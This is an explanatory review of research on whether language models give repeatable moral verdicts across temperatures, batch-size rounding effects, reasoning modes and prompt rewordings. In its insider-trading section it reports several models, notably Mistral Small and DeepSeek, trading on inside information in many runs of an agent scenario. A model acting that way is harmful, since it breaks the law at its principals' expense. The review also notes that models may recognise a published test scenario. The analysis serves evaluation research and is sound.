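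Researchers studied how moral robustness, the inverse of the average spread in repeated ratings, changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.3. They calculated it from token probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano. To check the calculations, they collected 50 ratings per persona and question from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. These ratings agreed well with the calculated curves.

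Robustness fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the five models kept the same ranking at every temperature tested. Moral susceptibility, which measures how much a model's average ratings differ between personas, changed less. As with paraphrases, temperature had less effect on the differences between prompts than on the variation within a single prompt.

The sampling formula allows curves to cross. For example, model A might have a margin of 1 on every yes-or-no question, while model B has a margin of 3 on nine questions in ten and an exact tie on the tenth. The table gives the average standard deviation of their answers, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

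| Temperature | Model A | Model B | Steadier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.05 | A |

A becomes more consistent than B below a temperature of about 0.17. Lowering the temperature makes A almost perfectly consistent, while B still answers at random on its tied questions. An auditor who tested at 0.1 would therefore call A more robust, though most users run the models at higher temperatures and would find B steadier.

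Costa and colleagues cite the curves to support ranking 15 models at temperature 0.1, which is below the range the curves cover. The five OpenAI models also have fairly similar robustness scores at that temperature, from 9.8 to 14.5, whereas the full ranking runs from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 33-fold difference between those two would probably remain at other temperatures, but smaller differences between models from different companies may not.

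The scores at the bottom of the ranking are hard to explain by margins alone. A robustness of 3.3 means an average spread of 0.3 rating points at a temperature of 0.1. A model whose ratings alternate between two neighbouring values can't have a spread of much more than 0.5, so to average 0.3 it would need the two values to be nearly tied on at least 60% of its ratings. It seems more likely that these models also varied between runs for some other reason.

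### The insider-trading sweep

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* found the largest temperature effect, in a test of what models do rather than what they judge to be right. The test used a scenario published by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in 2024, in which a model works as a trading agent under pressure and can break the law by trading on inside information. The study ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each setting and no top-p truncation. It also varied details of the scenario, such as the company's name, the formatting or the sentence structure, at a fixed temperature of 0.7, again with 300 runs per version.

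| Model | Share of runs with insider trading, temperature 0 to 1 | Range across temperatures | Range across rewordings at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at 0, peak of 53.3% at 0.6 | 48 points | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards | about 28 points | 48.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76% | 17 points | 71.3 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% | about 0 | 0 |

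Qwen's results are roughly what a weak preference against trading would produce. A model choosing between two options, with a margin of 0.6 against trading, would trade 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 30% at 0.7 and 35% at 1. Qwen's rate rose somewhat faster, to at least 16% at 0.3, and then levelled off at about 30%.

DeepSeek's results are harder to explain. In a choice between two options, raising the temperature moves the probability of the less likely one steadily towards 50%. DeepSeek's trading rate rose to about 50% by a temperature of 0.6, which would require an almost exact tie between the options, and then declined. The decline suggests that the decision depended on what the model wrote before acting, as in the earlier example of three openings. The most likely text may lead away from trading while many less likely texts lead towards it. But the peak of 53.3% is within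 sampling error of 50%, so the results do not establish that trading ever became DeepSeek's majority choice.

The paper describes Mistral as violating consistently at all temperatures. Its violation rate is consistent, but its individual decisions are not. If a model trades in 67% of runs, two runs disagree 44% of the time. A study that compared only the rates at two temperatures could therefore find no change in a model whose decisions often differ between runs.

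The three models that never traded also refused in all 27,000 runs of the reworded versions. This may reflect a firm disposition against insider trading, but the paper notes that the models may instead have learned in training to recognize this published scenario. In that case, temperature might affect their answers to unfamiliar dilemmas.

### Is there a separate noise floor of 3 to 10 points?

The researchers also repeated some settings six times, with 300 runs in each batch. The rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches, and by no less at low temperatures. They call this a noise floor and argue that it contradicts the common assumption that evaluations at temperature zero are reproducible.

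Some variation of this kind must appear in any finite sample. If a model trades with a fixed probability p and the runs are independent, the standard error of the rate over 300 runs is

√(p(1 − p)/300)

This is 1.3 points when p is 5%, 2.6 points when p is 30%, and at most 2.9 points, when p is 50%. The paper doesn't specify whether the 3 to 10 points is the gap between the highest and lowest of the six batches or their standard deviation, so it is unclear whether the variation is more than chance would give.

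Sampling error alone would put the highest and lowest of six batches about 2.5 standard errors apart on average, which is 3.2 points at a rate of 5%, 6.7 points at 30% and 7.3 points at 50%. At a rate of 50%, a gap of 10 points or more would occur about one time in seven. If the paper's figure is a gap, sampling error explains all of it, and there is no separate noise floor. If the figure is a standard deviation, 10 points is more than three times the largest possible standard error, and something else must have changed between batches.

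The gap seems the more likely explanation. If Mistral's rates had a standard deviation of 10 points from batch to batch, they would typically span about 32 points across the eleven temperature settings even if temperature had no effect, but they spanned only 17. The lack of a link with temperature is also unsurprising, because sampling error depends on the rate, and Mistral's rate was similar at every temperature. The same paper subtracts binomial noise before scoring how stable models are across paraphrases.

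The researchers are nevertheless right that temperature zero did not make the results reproducible. A deterministic model would have traded in all 300 runs or in none, but DeepSeek traded in 16 and Qwen in 5. Mistral traded in between 59% and 76% of runs, so at least 72 runs went against its majority choice.

The 48-point difference between DeepSeek's rates at temperatures 0 and 0.6 is large compared with its error on either reading. Its standard error from sampling is about 3 points. Even if each rate had an extra standard deviation of 10 points, the difference would be more than three times the combined standard error.

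### How both results can be true

Temperature can greatly affect a model's answers on one scenario and hardly affect them on average. GPT-3.5's choices at temperatures 0 and 1 differed on 6% of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, or about 28 of the 472. If all of these differences came from exact ties, on which two answers differ half the time, about 57 scenarios would be ties and the other 415 would be clear. An auditor who ran one of the 57 ties 300 times at each temperature could then correctly report a swing of 50 percentage points, while another who averaged over the whole set would correctly report 94% agreement.

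The insider-trading scenario shows how much temperature can change a model's answers, but one scenario cannot show how often this happens. Liu and colleagues' data cover many dilemmas and so give a better idea of how often, though only for four models that are now several generations old and only for questions with two options.

It also matters whether a study records a judgment or an action. A model might condemn insider trading every time someone asks and still trade in some runs of the scenario. The 48 points measure a change in conduct under pressure and may not carry over to the verdicts the same model would give on the same facts.

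Differences in wording can be large enough to hide the effect of temperature. For all three models in the sweep whose rates changed with temperature, rewording the scenario changed those rates more. The comparison slightly favours wording, because the researchers tried about 30 versions of the text and only eleven temperatures, and a larger set tends to have a wider range. But sampling error of 3 points can't explain differences of 20 to 50 points.

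*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* includes a more extreme case from three new dilemmas, which the researchers ran at a temperature of 0.7. They wrote five paraphrases at each of several levels of stakes and ran each version 100 times. In one dilemma, with the stakes held fixed, the rates at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action on two paraphrases differed by 99 percentage points, so it must have done so in at most 1% of runs on one and at least 99% on the other. Its answers to each paraphrase were nearly identical across runs, so lowering the temperature could hardly have made them more stable. An auditor who tested only one of the two wordings would have concluded that the model had a firm view.

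## Why can a verdict change when temperature is zero?

In the insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral still acted differently from run to run at temperature zero. Decoding at temperature zero is greedy, meaning the model always picks the highest-scoring next word. This involves no random choice, so the scores must have differed between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends partly on how many other people are using the server.

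### From a rounding error to a different word

To compute a score, a model adds up long lists of numbers. Computers store these as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. Eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in random orders.

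Many models run in BF16, a format almost as coarse as the three-digit example. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the smallest change that rounding made to the gap between a small model's two highest scores. It was 0.0625 in BF16, 0.0078 in the finer format FP16 and about a millionth in FP32, which takes twice the memory of either.

The order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores, and software libraries decide how to divide the work among them. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the library may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

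The same moral question might share a batch with three other requests at a quiet hour and thirty at a busy one, and users cannot see the batch. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that this varying load is the main reason nearly all services give varying answers at temperature zero. This effect, called batch nondeterminism, also occurs in models that run on other kinds of chip.

Rounding differences usually don't change the output, because the top token is far enough ahead, but they can when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These figures imply a logit gap of 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly zero in the second,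 so one or two rounding steps were enough to change the word.

After that word, the two runs do different calculations because their texts differ. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, tracked the internal state of five models up to the first differing token. The rounding differences stayed small and did not build up, then jumped at least twelvefold at the token that differed. The large difference therefore comes from the changed word, which can appear early or late in the text.

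### Why random timing is not the main cause

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is mostly wrong. According to this explanation, a GPU's cores add their results as they finish, so the order of addition varies at random. Some GPU operations do work this way, but generating text with a language model rarely requires them. Either a single core does the whole sum, or the library combines the partial totals in a fixed order. When the company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

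Batching seems a more likely cause of these changes than timing, which would change the scores even when the same batch ran twice. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text through a model alone twice, then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always had the same top tokens, but the batch changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions in FP16 and at 320 in BF16. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. Llama 3 8B gave varying answers through a commercial service, but not when they ran it on their own GPUs without the time-saving techniques that services use.

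A server can therefore be deterministic, always returning the same outputs for the same set of requests, and still give a user different answers to the same prompt depending on other people's requests.

Batch effects also differ from random noise. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the library used the same method for all three. With texts of 512 tokens, batch size made no difference. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top scores at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed it at none.

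An auditor who sends a prompt ten times within a minute when server traffic is low might get the same calculation every time and measure a noise floor of zero. Spreading the repeats over several days and times of day would show more of the variation that users encounter.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with reasoning mode off, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had at most an 8% chance of matching.

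All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was only in the wording.

The company then replaced the standard calculations with batch-invariant ones, which always add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, a standard method might divide a list of 1,000 numbers among however many cores are free, while the batch-invariant method always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

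The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard calculations and 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard calculations.

Some methods need less computation because few tokens are at risk of changing. Chu and colleagues let the model run normally and recheck a token only when the leading candidates have close scores. Rechecking 15% of tokens in one ordinary model and 19% in another made their outputs fully reproducible. A small reasoning model needed checks on about half its tokens because its leading candidates had close scores more often.

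Batch-invariant calculation makes a nearly tied verdict repeatable but no less arbitrary, because rounding may still determine which side it falls on.

### The closest verdicts are the most exposed

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities change. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, with batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They repeated each test 50 times with general-knowledge questions, and compared tokens only up to the point where any run diverged.

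The probabilities moved most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and barely moved when they were close to 0 or 1. The pattern was similar for every model and type of GPU. The raw scores varied by about the same amount across this range, so the difference comes from the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. If a model chooses between two tokens, a small change d in the gap between their raw scores changes the leading token's probability P by approximately P(1 − P) × d, which is largest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when P is near 1.

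The table applies this to a one-token verdict whose margin falls by 0.125, the size of the shift in the "know" and "have" example.

| Probability of the leading verdict | Probability after the shift | Greedy verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 47.4% | changes |
| 60% | 57.0% | stays the same |
| 90% | 88.8% | stays the same |
| 99% | 98.9% | stays the same |

Fu and colleagues argue that these shifts will noticeably affect text generated above temperature zero. For a one-token verdict at temperature 1, though, the effect is small compared with the randomness of sampling, and a shift of 3 percentage points would be hard to detect in 100 runs. At temperature zero, the same shift can turn a verdict that appeared in every run into one that never appears.

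*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. At low temperature, even a tiny change to the model shows up in its answers to these prompts. A dilemma on which a model is almost evenly split is similarly sensitive, so a changed verdict there need not mean that the model's moral view has shifted much.

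The margin at which flips occur depends on the number format. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's FP16 test, all 62 changes came at margins below 0.05. In a later BF16 test of a fine-tuned model, half the changes came at margins of 0.125 or less, and the largest margin was 0.5. With two possible verdicts, a margin of 0.05 gives the leading verdict a probability of 51%, and a margin of 0.5 gives it 62%. Numerical differences this small would therefore not flip a one-token verdict that the model favours at 90%.

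The dilemmas at risk of a changed verdict are those where the particular model only slightly favours one verdict over another, and these are not always the dilemmas that divide people. The GPT models in Russo and colleagues' study heavily favoured one verdict even on the most contested posts from "Am I the Asshole".

Researchers disagree about how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues found that variation increased with batch size on every model and GPU they tested. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The effect disappears suddenly at certain text lengths, which suggests that it depends on the exact dimensions of the calculation, so a trend across three or four batch sizes may not hold elsewhere.

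### New hardware and software

Hardware and software can also change the order of addition, as batch size can. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or a different version of the software library PyTorch may give different values, even though each gives the same value every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* also includes driver updates among the causes. An auditor who reruns a test a year later could therefore get a different verdict, even on a server that handles one request at a time.

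Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect of hardware and batch size. They ran four small models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs per configuration, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. In BF16, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

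They recommend FP32 to researchers who want to use greedy decoding with a single run. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they also built a hybrid that stores the model in BF16 and calculates in FP32. The hybrid used 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of its answers diverged.

These changes don't alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A provider can also replace the model without announcing it, which may change far more than the last digits of the scores.

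### Training a model to avoid near-ties

The fixes above all change how the computer runs the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to have fewer near-ties. Training normally penalizes a model for assigning a low probability to the correct next token. They added another penalty whenever the gap between the model's two highest scores was below a target. They set the target at twice an unusually large rounding shift, because the top score might fall by that much while the second-highest rises by as much.

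An earlier version of the training was meant to widen the gap between the correct token and its strongest rival, but it created new near-ties. When the correct token was ranked third or seventh, the training raised it until it was close to the leader. The final version therefore widens the lead of whichever token is already ahead, whether or not it is correct.

The test ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in BF16 on school mathematics problems. With ordinary fine-tuning, 53.8% of its answers differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32, compared with 38.1% with the extra penalty. The penalty also lowered the share of problems the model solved from 35.9% to 33.1%. Weaker versions lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 2.4 percentage points.

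Training made near-ties rarer, but the remaining ones were no less likely to change a token. The typical gap at which a token changed stayed at 0.125, because training doesn't affect the hardware's rounding. The benefit also didn't extend to other kinds of text, since a model trained on mathematics was no more stable when writing code. All the training experiments used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, so they reveal little about large commercial models.

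Applying this method to moral questions would also make a model more decisive about verdicts it barely favours, without giving it a better reason for them. Its resampling stability would improve at every temperature as its verdicts moved towards unanimity, and an auditor who compared the model before and after might conclude that it had acquired firmer moral views.

### Longer answers have more chances to diverge

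If each token has the same independent chance p of changing between two runs, the chance that a text of n tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of diverging, a one-token verdict diverges 0.1% of the time and a 1,000-token reasoning trace 63% of the time. Chu and colleagues measured higher rates in five open models on mathematics and coding problems, where between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed with the batch size, counting only tokens up to the first difference. The table compares 0.1% with both ends of that range.

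| Length of the text | 0.1% per token | 0.3% per token | 1.3% per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 tokens | 10% | 26% | 73% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The same setting can therefore make divergence much more likely for one model than for another. If each token had a 0.1% chance of diverging, traces of the average lengths that Madur recorded under light reasoning would diverge 3% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% of the time for Qwen3.5.

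The formula works well as an average over many prompts. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's mathematics test, about 0.65% of tokens changed and the answers averaged 119 tokens. The formula predicts that 54% of such answers would diverge, and the measured figure was 53.8%.

The average risk is a poor guide to a single prompt or a one-token verdict, because the risk is concentrated at a few near-ties, such as the 103rd token of the Feynman answers. The average might be 0.1%, but in the FP16 test about 4.4% of the positions with a gap below 0.05 changed, and none of the others did.

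### A different text can still give the same verdict

A verdict changes only if the text diverges and the new text leads to a different conclusion. Suppose two runs of a 1,000-token trace diverge 63% of the time. The flip rate is about 3% if 5% of the diverging pairs end in different verdicts, and about 32% if half of them do. When the output is a single-token verdict, any divergence changes the verdict.

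In 2024, Atil and colleagues asked five models multiple-choice questions, repeating each question ten times at temperature zero. They separately counted the questions on which all ten responses had identical text and those on which all ten gave the same final answer. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a route returns to its start | 46.0% | 99.6% |
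| Picking the funniest edit of a name | 0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o answered each question ten times. On questions about funny names, its wording was never identical across all ten runs, but its answer nearly always was. On college mathematics, its wording also varied on every question, and its answer changed at least once on half of them. Identical text is clearly the wrong test of a stable verdict, and how much answers vary depends heavily on the task. Longer outputs also tended to have less stable answers. The models tested are old, and none of the tasks involved moral judgment.

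Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged, but its accuracy on the same mathematics problems had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the twelve configurations. A constant score can hide changes in individual answers, because a problem that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right. On a harder test of 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or nearly three problems.

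*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that the text of outputs differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but that another language model judged the answers equivalent more than 99% of the time. Questions about a document's contents usually have one right answer, so differently worded answers tend to reach the same conclusion. Differently worded answers to a contested dilemma may not agree as often.

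Refusals are closer to moral verdicts, because the model has to decide whether to help with a harmful request. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three small models at temperature zero with different batch sizes. Under automatic scoring, the label on safety questions, such as "refused" or "complied", changed in 0.51% of comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were refusals in different words. This reduced the estimated rate over the whole set to about 0.16%, though that estimate rests on one person's reading.

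An audit that sorts free-form moral answers into categories could easily make the same mistake of counting a new phrasing as a new verdict. The risk may be greater with moral answers, since even van Nuenen and Sachdeva's human readers often disagreed about ambiguous ones.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that the automatic scoring had flagged. With standard calculations, 25 texts and 22 labels changed. With batch-invariant calculations, no texts or labels changed. The share of changed labels is high because of how the cases were chosen, so it doesn't show that a different text usually means a different decision. In a larger, automatically scored comparison of 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. Models whose texts changed more often also had more label changes, with a correlation of 0.91.

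These rates are far below the variation that Mistral showed at temperature zero in the insider-trading scenario. One reason may be that Kadadekar averaged over many prompts, most of which probably had a clear answer, while the trading study repeated a single prompt. If the model reaches a near-tie at an important point in its response to that prompt, the prompt's flip rate can be many times the average.

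The trading study did not record batch sizes, so it cannot show that they caused the variation. If they did, Mistral's trading rate at temperature zero would partly depend on how busy the servers were during the test. The rate would not measure how strongly the model leaned towards trading, and it could be different if the same test were run on another day.

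## Do models repeat their moral verdicts more reliably when they reason first?

When a model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, two runs have more chances to diverge, but different reasoning may well lead to the same verdict. Reasoning could therefore make verdicts either more repeatable or less repeatable.

Suppose a model faces a hard case, and each consideration it writes has a 60% chance of favouring "permissible". If it bases its answer on the first consideration alone, two runs agree 52% of the time. If it writes eleven independent considerations and sides with the majority, it answers "permissible" 75% of the time, and two runs agree 63% of the time. With 101 considerations, two runs agree 96% of the time. Longer reasoning involves more random draws, but it makes the verdict more repeatable here because the draws average out.

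The averaging works only if the considerations are independent, and in a trace each one depends on the text before it. If the first consideration determines the rest, eleven help no more than one, and agreement stays at 52%. Reasoning can also make a verdict less stable than it was without reasoning. Suppose a model always answers "wrong" when it answers immediately. If it raises an objection in a third of its traces and changes its verdict in half of those, it answers "wrong" 83% of the time and two runs agree only 72% of the time.

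Reasoning can also change a verdict without making it more or less repeatable. A model might answer "wrong" every time with reasoning off and "permissible" every time with it on. Most available experiments measured whether reasoning changes verdicts, which gives only indirect evidence about whether models repeat them.

### Five models with reasoning off and on

In May 2026, Madur published a comparison of five models, each with its reasoning mode off and on. The 100 scenarios include 15 trolley problems, 25 cases about values such as loyalty and sanctity, and 10 current disputes such as predictive policing. Another 30 come from 10 cases, each written in three versions that vary details such as a person's religion or income. The last 20 come from 10 cases, each worded two ways.

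Madur asked the model for a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence rating, a label for the ethical framework it had applied, and then two or three sentences of reasoning. With reasoning mode off, the verdict therefore normally came before any explanation. The framework label was one of six, including "utilitarian" (judging by outcomes) and "deontological" (judging by duties and rights). Madur collected three answers per scenario in each mode and counted how often the majority verdict differed between modes.

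| Model | Temperature | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | provider's default | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | provider's default | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Switching on reasoning changed 25 of about 500 majority verdicts, or 5%. The framework label changed more often than the verdict in every model, and Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label on the rationale more often than it changes the judgment.

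### Are the changes larger than the noise?

Within a single mode, the three answers disagreed on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the configuration. The changes in the table can't be compared directly with that range, because a majority of three changes less often than a single answer. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p, three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). The table shows how often this happens and how often the majorities of two separate batches of three would differ by chance.

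| Probability of the favoured verdict | Three runs fail to agree | Two majorities differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 48% | 19% |
| 90% | 27% | 5% |

By chance alone, two majority verdicts would differ at most two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Even a configuration whose answers varied on seven scenarios should therefore average no more than about five changed majorities. Claude and Gemini each had one, well below that figure, and GPT-5.5 had six, slightly above it. DeepSeek's eight and Qwen's nine are probably more than noise, although if chance produced 4.7 changes on average, it would produce nine or more about one time in twenty. Most configurations presumably varied on fewer than seven scenarios, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

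The noise floor for DeepSeek and Qwen has a further problem. Madur ran both at temperature zero, where a verdict close to a tie can look perfectly steady, but any change to the text before the verdict might flip it, even a reasoning trace that adds nothing morally relevant. A better control would be another change that shouldn't matter, and the reworded pairs provide a small one. With reasoning off, rewording the case changed the verdict on 2 of the 50 combinations of model and pair (4%), close to the 5% for switching on reasoning.

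With reasoning on, rewording changed the verdict on 4 of the 50 pairs. Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten consistent pairs to nine, and the other three models' counts did not change. The numbers are too small to show that reasoning makes verdicts less stable under rewording, but there is no sign that it helps.

Changes in the framework labels are harder to distinguish from noise. Within a single mode, the labels varied on 4 to 22 scenarios, so a noisy configuration could produce about 15 changed majorities by chance. Only DeepSeek, with 19, exceeds that. A label with six options will also vary more than a verdict with two, so the higher rate of relabelling may show only that the labels are less stable to begin with.

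Madur reports the variation within a mode as one range covering all ten configurations, which doesn't show whether models repeated their verdicts more often with reasoning on. The 2,963 raw responses are public, so another researcher could count the disagreements in each mode. But with three runs per scenario and so few disagreements, only a large difference would be detectable.

### The 21 disputed cases

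Agreement between the five models hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on. Madur then split the scenarios by the verdicts given with reasoning off. All five models agreed on 79, and at least one dissented on 21. The disputed cases include flag desecration, consensual cannibalism, and pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, which only Gemini found permissible.

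The five models form ten pairs. Across the 21 disputed cases, the average number of pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 with reasoning off to 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on ten cases, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. A test on these counts gave a p-value of 0.026, but Madur notes that this would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. Alpha on these cases rose from 0.08 to 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval for the rise of −0.05 to 0.36.

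When five models split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, and when they split three to two, four pairs agree. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs therefore means that 15 of the 21 disputed cases had a single dissenter. Reasoning added about 27 agreeing pairs on these cases, roughly equivalent to seven lone dissenters joining the majority. On the 79 agreed cases, it produced four new lone dissenters, which removed 16 agreeing pairs. The net gain across all 1,000 pairs is about one percentage point.

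Some of this movement would have occurred without reasoning. Madur chose the disputed cases because the models disagreed on them in one set of runs. Dissents that arose by chance will tend to disappear when the models answer again, with or without reasoning, and new ones will appear among the cases that had none. To avoid this, a researcher could use one batch of runs to pick the disputed cases and a separate batch, with reasoning off, to measure agreement. Without that comparison, the narrowing is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more.

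Agreement between models is also different from stability, because five models could converge on the same majority verdict while each became less likely to repeat its own answers.

The study's clearest claim in favour of reasoning is that it makes verdicts more consistent across versions of a case that vary a person's background. With reasoning on, the share of cases with inconsistent verdicts fell from 30% to 10% for DeepSeek and from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Each model judged only ten such cases, so the improvement amounts to four fewer inconsistent results across the three models. In at least one case, the versions also differ in ways that matter morally. With reasoning off, DeepSeek excused a parent who stole food for hungry children but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. The study counts this as an inconsistency, though many people would make the same distinction.

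### How much reasoning did the models do?

Madur used each provider's lightest reasoning setting, or close to it. Claude's average trace was only a sentence or two long, so its 1% figure reflects very little reasoning and may not predict the effect of a long trace. The two models that wrote the longest traces also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Five models are too few to show whether trace length is responsible. Gemini also has no setting that turns reasoning off completely, so its comparison is between minimal and light reasoning.

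The scenarios also limit the conclusions. Madur based them on well-known examples from moral philosophy, and no panel of ethicists checked them. The models' training data almost certainly includes discussions of many of these dilemmas. A model that has learned the standard answer to a famous case will probably give it whether or not it reasons first, so the study may understate how often reasoning changes verdicts on unfamiliar cases.

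### Asking for the explanation first

An auditor can also make an ordinary model write before it judges by asking for the explanation first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this in March 2026 in a study of 2,939 "Am I the Asshole" posts. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B at a temperature of 0.4. Their standard prompt asked for the verdict first. On 100 unaltered posts, they also tried a prompt that asked for a one-paragraph explanation first, and one that moved the same instructions into the system message, a separate text that sets up the model's task.

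| Model | Three identical runs fail to agree (all posts) | Verdict changes when the explanation comes first (100 posts) | Verdict changes when the instructions move (100 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |
| Average | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The first column of figures gives the noise floor for three runs. If the runs vary between only two verdicts, the noise floor for two runs is two thirds as high, or about 5.5% on average. Asking for the explanation first appears to have changed four times as many verdicts as chance would.

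However, the 100 posts are harder than the full set. The researchers chose 25 posts for each of four GPT-4.1 verdicts, so in half of them GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one. In the full set, more than half of all verdicts blamed only the other person, and those were by far the steadiest. When the researchers edited the posts, 8.9% of these verdicts flipped, compared with 54.0% of those that blamed nobody. The noise on the 100 posts must therefore be higher than 5.5%, but no one measured it. It would have to be about four times that rate to explain the whole effect. For Claude, whose verdicts changed on only 13 posts, two or three times the usual rate would be enough.

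Moving the instructions changed almost as many verdicts as asking for the explanation first, although it gave the models no extra chance to reason. So the 22.8% may have little to do with reasoning. It could be the usual effect of changing the prompt when a case is close to a tie.

The overall balance of verdicts shifted much less than the individual verdicts did. The share of answers that blamed one person alone fell from 71.0% to 67.2% when the explanation came first, which suggests that most of the changes cancelled out. That would happen if the explanation-first prompt mainly resampled verdicts that were already uncertain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't repeat that prompt, so we can't tell from their data whether it gives more repeatable verdicts than the standard one.

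### Reasoning models under three prompts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Each judged 1,200 texts, most of them edited versions of posts, under the three prompts that ask for a fixed verdict. The researchers report an overall flip rate of 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ. They compare this with the 22% to 28% they found for pairs of these prompts with ordinary models, and conclude that reasoning does not remove the sensitivity to prompt format.

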